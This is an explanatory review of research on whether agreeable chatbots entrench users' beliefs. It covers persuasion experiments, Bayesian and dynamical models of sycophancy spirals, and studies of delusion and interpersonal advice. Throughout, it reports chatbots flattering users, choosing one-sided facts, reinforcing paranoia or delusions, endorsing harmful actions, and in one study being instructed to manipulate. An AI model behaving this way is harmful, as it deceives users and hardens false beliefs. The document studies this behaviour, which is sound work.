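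*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the spread of opinion as well as the average. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six current models, which were not instructed to persuade. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control. Among those who discussed policy, individual ratings moved up or down by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on questions about American politics and 0.10 on questions about AI policy. When other citizens had discussed the same proposals in organised group meetings, the spread of their opinions had narrowed.

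These increases were statistically significant when the researchers compared opinions before and after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so the result is suggestive at best. A wider spread also doesn't prove that people moved further in the direction they already leaned. The spread can grow if people near the middle scatter to both sides, or if some of them switch sides and end up further from the middle than they started. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed, so if the conversations pushed people apart, they don't seem to have done so along party lines.

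### What the scale leaves out

On a rating scale that ends at 100, someone who answers 95 can rise by only five points, and someone who answers 100 can't rise at all, however much surer they become. The people who are most certain at the start therefore have the least room to show that a chatbot strengthened their beliefs.

Researchers know about this and try to avoid it. For their first set of conversations in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support, so that people's views could move either way. Teng and colleagues picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale. Both choices make sense for measuring persuasion, but they leave out many of people's strongest beliefs.

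The ceiling also makes it hard to compare people who already agree with people who don't. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots' advantage over humans was 8.7 points among participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers point out that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. A small shift among these people is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has little effect on them.

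An experiment can miss a hardening belief when its questions are too few or too narrow. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a particular policy. In the first experiment, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. Their answers to two questions about funding changed only slightly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the system had little effect or had affected a part of the attitude that the questions didn't cover.

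In a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, the researchers replaced the two questions with seven sliders that covered three aspects of the attitude and left more room at the top of the scale. The effect was 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the first experiment (both relative to people who read an expert's story instead). The better questions may explain some of the increase, but the comparison can't show how much, because the topic had also changed and the researchers had expected larger effects on a less polarising subject.

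Extra sliders for a person's position still don't measure how sure they are of it. Before chatbots became a concern, psychologists had found that certainty can change separately from position. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* reports an experiment in which researchers gave participants a persuasive message labelled strong or weak, and led them to think they had resisted it either by arguing against it or by thinking of support for their own view. Neither the label nor the supposed method of resistance detectably affected participants' attitudes. But among those who thought they had argued against the message, certainty averaged 6.93 when the message was labelled strong and 6.38 when it was labelled weak.

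An experimenter who measured only attitudes would have concluded that nothing had happened. The result also suggests that a chatbot that argues against a belief could make it firmer, as an agreeable one could. If the chatbot argues well but fails to persuade, some people might end up surer than before, and a persuasion experiment would record the failure but not the added certainty.

In two of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) asked participants how confident they were in their attitudes and used the answers to tailor the chatbots' arguments. After the conversation, they repeated the attitude scale but not the confidence question, so they could not measure whether participants had become more certain.

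Standard experiments don't measure resistance to counter-evidence either, because nobody challenges the participants after the second rating. The bookseller's belief had hardened, but only her brother's survey revealed it. A follow-up survey months later does test an attitude to some extent, since participants have heard other people's views in the meantime. However, the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained, not how well people could now defend the view they started with.

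### The experimenter's topic and the experimenter's chatbot

Hackenburg and colleagues built their list of about 700 issues from topics on the polling company YouGov's website and further policy stances written by GPT-4o. They removed topics that referred to individual people or made sense only in Britain, then assigned each participant an issue at random. The bookseller might have discussed rail fares, but not the cycle lane outside her shop, and Allan Brooks could not have discussed the mathematical theory he developed with ChatGPT.

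A random issue may be one that the participant has hardly thought about. Their opinion on it is probably easier to change than a belief they hold dear, and there is less conviction to harden. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) similarly object that people in these experiments often have to debate prepared claims that may not match their views. Participants in their study wrote their own opening arguments, but the researchers still assigned the topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

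The instruction to persuade matters at least as much as the topic. A participant who already agreed with the assigned stance received more reasons for it, while one who disagreed received rebuttals. A default chatbot that leans toward agreement might have encouraged both participants in the views they already held. The average effect of 9.4 points is therefore the effect of a chatbot told to persuade, and someone who uses a chatbot to think aloud at home may have a very different experience.

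That average probably still includes some reinforcement. People who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points. If they made up half the participants, the other half must have moved by about 3.6 points to bring the average down to 9.4. Many in that second half would have moved further in a direction they already leaned, but an average that combines both groups can't show how large this effect was.

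Some experiments have not told the chatbot to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the chatbot to hold one of these views in two of the groups and gave it no view in a third. A fourth group recorded their opinions without talking to a chatbot. The study had 616 participants.

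Opinions moved toward whichever view the chatbot was assigned, and moved further when it was assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved toward that view when the chatbot was assigned none. A chatbot without instructions can evidently still push people one way, so a default chatbot isn't the same as one that merely repeats the user's opinions.

Frantzi and colleagues also used a second AI model to classify whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic in each conversation. They defined sycophancy as reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it, and nearly every conversation was classified as sycophantic. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, although it affected how people experienced the conversation.

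This finding is some evidence against the idea that flattery moves opinions, but the researchers had few conversations without sycophancy for comparison, which weakens it. It also doesn't show whether opinions hardened. Participants gave their opinion on a single scale from 0 to 10, so someone who answered 3 before and after a flattering conversation may have become much surer of that answer, or may have been unaffected.

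### Short sessions and rare cases

Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks, whereas the average conversation in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes. If beliefs harden because a chatbot agrees with someone day after day, a single-session experiment is unlikely to detect the change.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few conversations are unlikely to change someone's mind on a question where they already have strong views, so researchers may need to follow people over many conversations and a long time. After their 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly called for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

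In Talk2AI, a longer study, Carrillo and colleagues analysed data from 770 Italian adults who each talked to the same chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After every session, participants rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how strong their initial arguments still seemed. The second rating, which the researchers call conviction stability, is closer to a measure of entrenchment than anything in the standard design.

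However, the conversations were not much like those between an agreeable chatbot and its user. The researchers added a hidden instruction to each participant's first message, telling the chatbot to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. They also showed participants cards encouraging them to challenge the chatbot. This probably made the debates livelier, but it means the data are mostly about repeated argument. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot may have been more likely to stay.

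Averages also hide rare, severe effects. If a chatbot did nothing to 999 users in every thousand but drove the remaining one 50 points further into a false belief, the average change would be 0.05 points, which nobody would notice on a 100-point scale. Frantzi and colleagues recorded 452 chatbot conversations, and a sample of that size would have nearly a two-in-three chance of containing no such user. A sample as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues recruited in 2025 would probably contain dozens, but the average change would still be 0.05 points.

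Researchers can look beyond the average. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close a risk felt to people's own lives and compared their groups at different points of the distribution, from the lowest tenth of answers to the highest. The AI system mostly raised the low end, so fewer people felt the issue had nothing to do with them. But even this kind of analysis would miss a change in one person in a thousand. Paid volunteers in short sessions may also be less vulnerable than the people in the reported delusion cases, so an experiment could miss the rare cases even if its statistics were perfect.

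### Change that would have happened anyway

A chatbot can also keep a belief from weakening. Suppose a group of people wrongly believe that a supplement cures migraine, and rate their confidence at 80 out of 100. Over the next month, some of them discuss it only with friends, who object, and their confidence falls to 60. The others also discuss it with a chatbot, which tells them that their friends haven't looked into the matter properly, and their confidence stays at 80.

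The before-and-after change among the chatbot users is zero, but the chatbot's true effect is 20 points. Asking more questions about the attitude wouldn't solve this problem, because certainty and resistance, even if measured perfectly, could stay level among chatbot users while falling among people who didn't use the chatbot.

Before-and-after figures alone can also suggest an effect that the chatbot may not have caused. In DeliberationBench, they would have suggested that talking to a chatbot about policy drives opinions apart. Once Hewitt and colleagues compared people who had discussed policy with those who had discussed travel, they could no longer be confident that the policy conversations were responsible. Talk2AI has no group that went without a chatbot for the four weeks, so if convictions stayed level, nobody could tell whether the conversations had preserved them, weakened them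 more slowly than ordinary life would have, or made no difference.

A randomised control group fixes this, but only if the study lasts long enough. In a nine-minute experiment, people in the control group have no time to hear objections from their friends. Both groups would finish at 80, and the researchers would correctly report that the chatbot had no effect over nine minutes. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues compared people with a control group up to ten months later, but those participants had talked about each issue in only one or a few sessions.

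The control group's task also matters. Frantzi and colleagues had theirs speak their views into a recorder, which helps separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking aloud. In DeliberationBench, the control group talked with a chatbot about travel, which separates the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of using a chatbot at all. Neither comparison addresses the worry that chatbots take the place of friends who would have disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues write that nobody can judge the overall effect of AI persuasion without knowing how often it displaces other influences, and the same is true of reinforcement.

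### How much a better before-and-after test can fix

A pre-post test can detect hardening, and researchers could correct some of the faults in their analysis with data they already have. They can use each participant's ratings from before and after to calculate the own-side shift and the change in spread. They also need a control group, because extreme ratings tend to drift back toward the middle when people answer twice. If the own-side shift is −2 for the controls and +1 for the chatbot users, the chatbot's effect is 3 points, although the users moved by only 1.

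A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), was designed to score reinforcement separately from switching sides. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two health supplements from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the chatbot, which had a hidden goal, or turned over cards that favoured one side. The researchers recorded whether participants who already leaned towards the chatbot's side came to believe it more strongly, as in a move from 60 to 90, and whether those who began on the other side switched.

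The chatbot strengthened existing beliefs about public policy and the investments more often than the cards did. For the investments, it did so more often still when the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics. For the supplements, the chatbot without those instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues could therefore use an ordinary before-and-after rating to detect both more and less reinforcement than in their control group. They also checked whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of their payment in line with their final view, which is some indication of how much the belief mattered to them.

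Their measure has weaknesses too. It counted people who started at exactly 50 as candidates for strengthening, although they had no leaning to strengthen, and it could not register any strengthening in people who started at 100. The chatbot was still pursuing a goal the researchers had chosen, and each person was measured around a single session. Rathje and colleagues avoided a different weakness by measuring certainty as well as extremity.

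With a control group and better questions, researchers can stop opposite shifts from cancelling and can record changes in certainty. They can also leave out any instruction to persuade, as Hewitt and colleagues did. Even with these changes, a ten-minute session is still short and doesn't show how someone would respond to good evidence against their view. So if a common persuasion experiment finds no average change in belief, that is weak evidence that chatbots don't affect beliefs. It isn't evidence that chatbots harden beliefs either, since a chatbot with no effect would produce the same result.

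## How could repeated agreement make a belief firmer?

Batista and Griffiths use a short probability argument to show that agreement can make each user surer while average belief stays the same. The steps are easiest to follow with small numbers.

### Why the average can stay still

Suppose a hundred residents of the bookseller's town are unsure whether cycle lanes reduce shops' takings. From what they have seen so far, each thinks there is a 60% chance that lanes reduce takings and a 40% chance that they make no difference. If they do, takings will have fallen on three quarters of the streets with a lane. If lanes make no difference, takings will have fallen on only a quarter of those streets, for other reasons.

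Each resident now talks to a chatbot:

1. The resident tells the chatbot a hunch. Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice each hunch as often as they believe it, so 60 residents say that lanes cut trade and 40 say that they make no difference.
2. The chatbot replies with an example of a street, drawn as if the hunch were true. Of the 60 residents, 45 hear about a street where takings fell and 15 about one where they held up. Of the 40, 10 hear about a fall and 30 about steady takings.
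3. The resident assumes that the chatbot picked the street at random, and updates using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A fall in takings is three times as likely if lanes cut trade as if they don't. Confidence that lanes cut trade therefore rises from 60% to 82% among the 55 residents who heard about a fall, and drops to 33% among the 45 who heard about steady takings. The average across all 100 is still 60%.

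This works for any starting numbers. Write h for a hypothesis, d₀ for the evidence a user starts with and d₁ for the chatbot's example. After seeing the example, the user's probability for h is

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁ | d₀)

The last term, p(d₁ | d₀), is how likely the user thought that example was, averaged over all the hypotheses. The average belief after the conversation is this formula multiplied by how often the chatbot supplies d₁, summed over every possible example. The chatbot draws its examples from users' hunches, and users voice each hunch in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so the chatbot supplies each example exactly as often as users expected. That frequency is also p(d₁ | d₀), so the two terms cancel. The sum is then p(h | d₀), the probability before the conversation.

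Individual users grow surer as the conversation continues. A resident who said that lanes cut trade, and has now heard seven examples of falling takings and three of steady ones, is 99% sure that they do. A neighbour who said that lanes make no difference, and heard three examples of falling takings and seven of steady ones, thinks there is only a 2% chance that they cut trade. Eventually about 60 residents will be almost certain that lanes cut trade and about 40 will be almost certain that they don't, but the average confidence that they do will still be 60%. If the chatbot had picked real streets at random, all hundred residents would have moved toward the right answer.

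Batista and Griffiths prove the result about averages for users who voice a fresh hunch in each round, but when they explain why an individual grows surer, they assume that the chatbot keeps drawing on the same hunch. The difference doesn't matter, because each fresh hunch comes from beliefs that the earlier examples have already shifted, and any given sequence of examples is equally likely under both assumptions.

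The residents also become harder to correct. At the start, one genuine report of steady takings would have lowered any resident's confidence from 60% to 33%. The resident who is now 99% sure would need five such reports before she thought that lanes probably make no difference.

As with the opposite shifts described earlier, the average would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise from zero to about 49 points. The own-side shift wouldn't help, because all hundred residents started at 60% and 40 of them moved the other way. Any one resident's ratings would also show the hardening, because in this example a person's rating and their certainty are the same number. The example therefore can't represent the bookseller, whose rating stayed the same.

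### Which assumptions matter

The average stays exactly the same only under special conditions. If each of the hundred residents told the chatbot the view they thought more likely, all would say that lanes cut trade, and the average would rise from 60% to about 70% after one example. If they voiced hunches in proportion to their beliefs but the chatbot always chose the most flattering example, the average would rise to about 62%. A before-and-after test with enough participants could detect either shift.

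For a belief to harden, users only need to treat the chatbot's examples as independent evidence and give each new one some weight. A resident who knew that the chatbot was choosing streets to match her hunch would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%. Most real users are probably somewhere in between. They know that chatbots are agreeable but are still impressed by a specific example.

### A guessing game with numbers

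Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of a puzzle from Peter Wason's 1960 study. In that study, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes, participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted the rule. People often guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then test triples such as 8-10-12, which fit the guess. The rule was that the numbers increase, so these triples always fitted it too and never exposed the mistake. People who tried more triples that broke their guess tended to find the rule sooner.

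Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that looking for confirming cases is often an efficient way to learn, but that it misleads people whose guess is narrower than the truth.

In the new version, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and showed them the triple 2-4-6. The participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then chose another triple to show them, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

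Each participant had one of five chatbots. One showed triples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by two". Another showed triples that broke the guess but fitted the true rule, such as 2-8-14. One worked through a prepared list of random even numbers. The default chatbot ran the game without any instructions about which triples to choose. The results for these four were:

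| Triples the participant saw | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The fifth chatbot also had no instructions about triples, but Batista and Griffiths told it to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent. Of its participants, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the difference is about six people, which is too few to conclude that flattery helped. But there is no sign that the flattering tone did extra damage, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than tone.

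If the study had included only the default chatbot, a before-and-after test would have found that confidence rose by only about five points. The difference between the default chatbot's users and the people who saw random triples was 62 points, mostly because the random-triples group lost confidence that the chatbot's users kept. Someone who had guessed "increases by two" would have learned from a triple such as 14-2-8 that the guess was wrong, but the default chatbot's users seem to have seen few triples like that. The migraine sufferers in the earlier example kept believing in a supplement for much the same reason.

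Every participant used a chatbot, so the 62-point gap doesn't measure the effect of using one rather than thinking for oneself. Participants also didn't propose their own triples, as Wason's did, so they couldn't escape a bad run of examples by testing 1-2-3. People outside the experiment can usually look for evidence elsewhere. The gap shrinks to 26 points when the comparison is with triples chosen to contradict the guess.

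In the random group, 16.1% of people also dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guess. If the people who dropped out were unusually confident, the random group's measured average fall in confidence is too large. But even if they had all kept their original confidence, the average would still have fallen by about 48 points, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

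The findings on discovery are weaker than those on confidence. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people who saw confirming triples would find the rule less often than those who saw disconfirming ones. They did, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) wasn't statistically significant. The disconfirming triples may not have helped much. Someone who has just given up on "increases by two" might guess from 2-8-14 that the rule is "goes up in equal steps", which is also wrong. Random triples are more likely to rule out several wrong guesses at once.

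Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved much like the one they had told to confirm guesses. Their equivalence test allowed the two groups' discovery rates to differ by almost 12 percentage points, a generous margin when only 5.9% of the default group found the rule. It is also unclear whether the default chatbot's responses came from a tendency to agree with users. A language model given 2-4-6 may produce 8-10-12 next because it continues the pattern, whatever the user has guessed. Batista and Griffiths list this pull toward a consistent continuation as a possible cause, alongside training on human approval, and the result for the participant is the same either way.

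The puzzle is also very different from questions about politics or health. Participants had formed their guesses moments earlier, had no stake in them and typically finished in under six minutes. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that deeply held beliefs may be harder to shift, but add that chatbots might be even more agreeable about sensitive subjects. The experiment is good evidence that people can mistake selected examples for fair ones. Testing whether this happens with beliefs they care about requires experiments on political and personal topics.

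### When the chatbot agrees only some of the time

The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's model always draws on the user's hunch. Real chatbots often give impartial answers, which could correct a mistaken hunch. Chandra and colleagues used a computer simulation to find out how much agreement it takes to lead someone to a false belief.

The simulated user has to judge which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and initially assigns each a 50% probability. In each round of conversation, the user states an opinion, the chatbot gathers relevant data and chooses a reply, and the user updates those probabilities using Bayes' rule. The sycophancy rate is the chance that the chatbot chooses the reply that best supports the user's opinion. Otherwise, it reports something true, picked at random.

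Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became more than 99% confident in the false claim. In the basic version, the chatbot could invent evidence and the user assumed it was impartial. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, spirals were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10% than with an impartial chatbot, and half of users ended up in one at 100%.

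Half is the expected result at 100%, because the replies depend only on the user's opinion and contain no information about which claim is true. A user who starts undecided is therefore as likely to end up wrong as right. If the other half became just as sure of the truth, the average belief would still be 50%, as Batista and Griffiths's model would predict. The significant increase at 10% doesn't mean that spirals were common, because with 10,000 conversations even a small increase can be statistically significant.

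Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, so that it could flatter users only by choosing which true facts to mention. For example, a chatbot might tell a worried parent about a vaccine's real side effects but leave out how rare they are. Spirals became much less common, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was already significant at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

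The other remedy was to make the user suspect flattery. This user starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then revises that estimate along with the belief about vaccines. Spirals again became much rarer. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%, but declined from about 60% upward. When a chatbot flatters nearly all the time, the user detects the flattery, disregards what the chatbot says and stays close to 50%, so moderate flattery is more dangerous to a suspicious user.

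Among suspicious users, restricting the chatbot to true facts unexpectedly led to more spirals than letting it make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected facts are harder to detect than inventions. Combining the remedies still led to fewer spirals than using the truthful chatbot with trusting users.

These results show that even careful, rational people can be led into a false belief this way. Only the sycophancy rate changed from one set of conversations to the next, so within the simulation it must have caused the increase in spirals. But a simulation can't show how many real users are at risk. The Decoder similarly notes that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a choice between two answers and that real users are likely to behave very differently.

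Real people may resist an agreeable chatbot better than an ideal reasoner in some respects, although Chandra and colleagues see their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. The trusting user in the simulation treats the hundredth supportive reply as new evidence, just like the first. A real person may get bored, notice that the chatbot is repeating itself, or ask a friend. People reason less well than the simulated user in many ways, but being slow to update could protect them here.

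The simulated users also start with no opinion, so those who spiral resemble Brooks more than the bookseller. The simulation explains how a weak leaning can grow into a conviction. But a before-and-after test would miss this change only if it averaged people whose beliefs had moved in opposite directions.

### When evidence stops working

In Batista and Griffiths's model, a user's confidence gets closer and closer to 100% for as long as the agreement continues. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, propose a model in which it levels off. They describe conviction with a number H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a false view over the true one. At H = 0 the user is undecided, and a positive H means that they lean toward the false view. For a user with no natural leaning either way, and leaving out random noise, H changes over time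 as

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H − kμ

The first term, aH, is the push from the chatbot. The number a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so the push disappears if either is zero. The second term is the user's tendency to drift back toward being undecided, which becomes very strong at extreme levels of conviction because sinh grows steeply. The third term is the evidence for the true view, μ, multiplied by the weight k that the user gives to its source.

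If a is less than 2r, any conviction fades back into doubt. If a is more than 2r, being undecided becomes unstable, and the user drifts toward one view or the other. With r at 0.5 and a at 1.5, for example, a user who drifts toward the false view settles at about 84% confidence in it.

A small increase in the strength of the evidence can then greatly reduce the user's confidence. If the evidence's weighted strength, kμ, is 0.30, this user stays 76% sure of the false view, but at 0.35 their confidence falls to about 13%. Without the chatbot's push, even the weaker evidence would have lowered it to 43%. This is close to entrenchment, and it suggests that an entrenched belief may look immovable until shortly before the person gives it up, much as Brooks's did.

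The equation also helps explain why restricting a chatbot to true facts isn't enough. If the chatbot picks facts that suit the user, the evidence is no longer independent of H, so it accumulates in favor of the user's belief and adds to the effect of a. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the evidence comes from, as well as whether it is true. They also suggest starting several conversations from nearly neutral positions that lean slightly one way or the other. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence across them, it may be sycophantic.

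All of this is theory. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equation to data from real users, and nobody has shown that a person's fondness for flattery can be measured as a single number. The sudden collapse follows from the form of the equation they chose. Researchers can now look for the specific pattern their model predicts, in which a belief resists weak evidence and then collapses all at once.

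### A chatbot that changes with the conversation

In these models the user's beliefs change but the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. Real chatbots compose each reply from the whole conversation so far, so their behaviour can change too. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on this. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

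Dohnány and colleagues argue that people give too much weight to information that fits their beliefs and tend to reason toward comforting conclusions. A chatbot adapts to what the user has written and tends to validate it. Suppose a man mentions that his colleagues left him out of a lunch and wonders whether they meant to. The chatbot says that his suspicion is understandable, which makes him more suspicious. His next message shows this, and the chatbot adapts to it in turn. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. The user is reading his own interpretation, but it now seems to come from a confident and knowledgeable outsider.

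They tested the idea in 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. Each conversation began with the missed lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and each chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user in the next turn, and vice versa, with effects of similar size (0.37 and 0.45).

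The same model played both parts and rated the results, and some of its instructions were to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues accept that we can learn little about human thinking from a simulated user. Their test does show that GPT-4o-mini adopts the suspicion in a conversation and continues it. They also say nobody knows how common the loop is among real users, with or without a mental illness.

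Mehta and colleagues provide a better test, because they analysed the chat logs of 19 human users. In their statistical model, the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages contributed about equally to the chance that the user's next message would be delusional. The largest influence they found was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its own later replies. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this influence had multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven.

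None of the mathematical models includes this effect. They assume that the chatbot agrees with the user's current opinion, so a user who began to have doubts would get replies supporting them. A chatbot that also sticks to what it wrote earlier could keep defending a theory after the user began to question it. Mehta and colleagues point out that developers often treat consistency as a virtue, and they recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false. If they are right, making chatbots less flattering would solve only part of the problem.

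Psychiatrists from King's College London and a German university have suggested another loop, which they call an "amplification spiral". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reports that in this spiral a chatbot is sycophantic, mirrors the way a user writes, and tailors what it writes to the individual. Mirroring builds trust between people and may also build trust in a chatbot. Tailoring can give users the impression that the chatbot thinks like them. On this account, a chatbot that does all three can help build a false belief as well as endorse it.

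Agreement determines which examples the user sees, and the Bayesian models suggest that mirroring and personalisation could affect how much weight the user gives each one. A bored or sceptical person would take a chatbot's tenth supportive reply less seriously than its first, but someone who feels that the chatbot understands him might take both equally seriously, as the simulated users do.

There is little direct evidence for this. The psychiatrists call their spiral a hypothesis and stress that no reported case has established a causal link, according to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*. Dohnány and colleagues also cite a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming that complicates the idea that feeling companionship makes people easier to influence. When people answered general-knowledge questions with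 a chatbot's advice, the intelligence they attributed to it predicted changes in their beliefs better than the consciousness they attributed to it. People have good reason to defer to a well-informed source on general knowledge, so companionship may matter more when they ask a chatbot about their colleagues or their marriage.

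## Does one conversation with an agreeable chatbot harden beliefs?

If people mistake a chatbot's selected examples for representative ones, as the probability models assume, a conversation with an agreeable chatbot should make them surer of what they already thought. Researchers have tested this on political opinions, real quarrels and choices about money. A chatbot instructed to agree made people's political attitudes slightly more extreme and more certain. Default chatbots have not clearly had this effect. In one large experiment, a default chatbot moved people away from the side they first favoured, even though it flattered them.

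### Political opinions

Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the four versions of the chatbot. One had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view, and another to question it and raise other perspectives. The default version had no instructions, and the control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

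The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 percentage points compared with the conversation about pets. Iyer reports that the validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04, presumably compared with the same control group. The default chatbot did not significantly increase extremity.

The challenging chatbot therefore softened attitudes almost as much as the validating one hardened them, and it also lowered certainty. This is mildly encouraging, but it means the size of the effect depends heavily on which conditions are compared. Comparing the two chatbots directly would have shown a gap of about five points in extremity, nearly twice the effect of the validating chatbot on its own.

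The next experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. In the last experiment, the researchers tried to find out why agreement hardens attitudes. An agreeable chatbot usually tells people that they are right and also gives them facts that support their view. To separate the two, the researchers had 1,183 people talk to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot was either validating or disagreeable, and it either supplied facts or supplied none.

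When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the hardening, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than a flattering tone.

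The evidence for that conclusion has two weaknesses. The disagreeable fact-giving chatbot probably softened attitudes somewhat, as in the gun-control experiment, so the gap between it and the agreeable one doesn't show how far one-sided facts harden an attitude on their own. Each group also had at most about 300 people, so a small effect of validation could have gone unnoticed.

If the facts a chatbot presents harden beliefs more than its praise does, making chatbots less gushing won't help much. A chatbot could drop every compliment and still answer the bookseller's question about the cycle lane with four streets where trade fell and none where it held up. She might not notice the omission. Participants in these experiments considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although the researchers had told the first to take the participants' side and the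 second to challenge it.

### Quarrels with other people

Most people have heard the arguments about gun control many times, but when they ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, its reply may be the first outside opinion they get, and it is based only on their side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot sides with the user.

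They began by measuring how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The models endorsed the action in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the statements.

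The 50% overall gap between models and people mentioned earlier comes from a preprint of this study. The published figure is 49%, which matches the average of the other three figures, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%.

These rates show that the models were very likely to support the user when they took a side. They leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a clear position, as did 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions.

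Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the difference in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who got the endorsing version and people who got the critical one.

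| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

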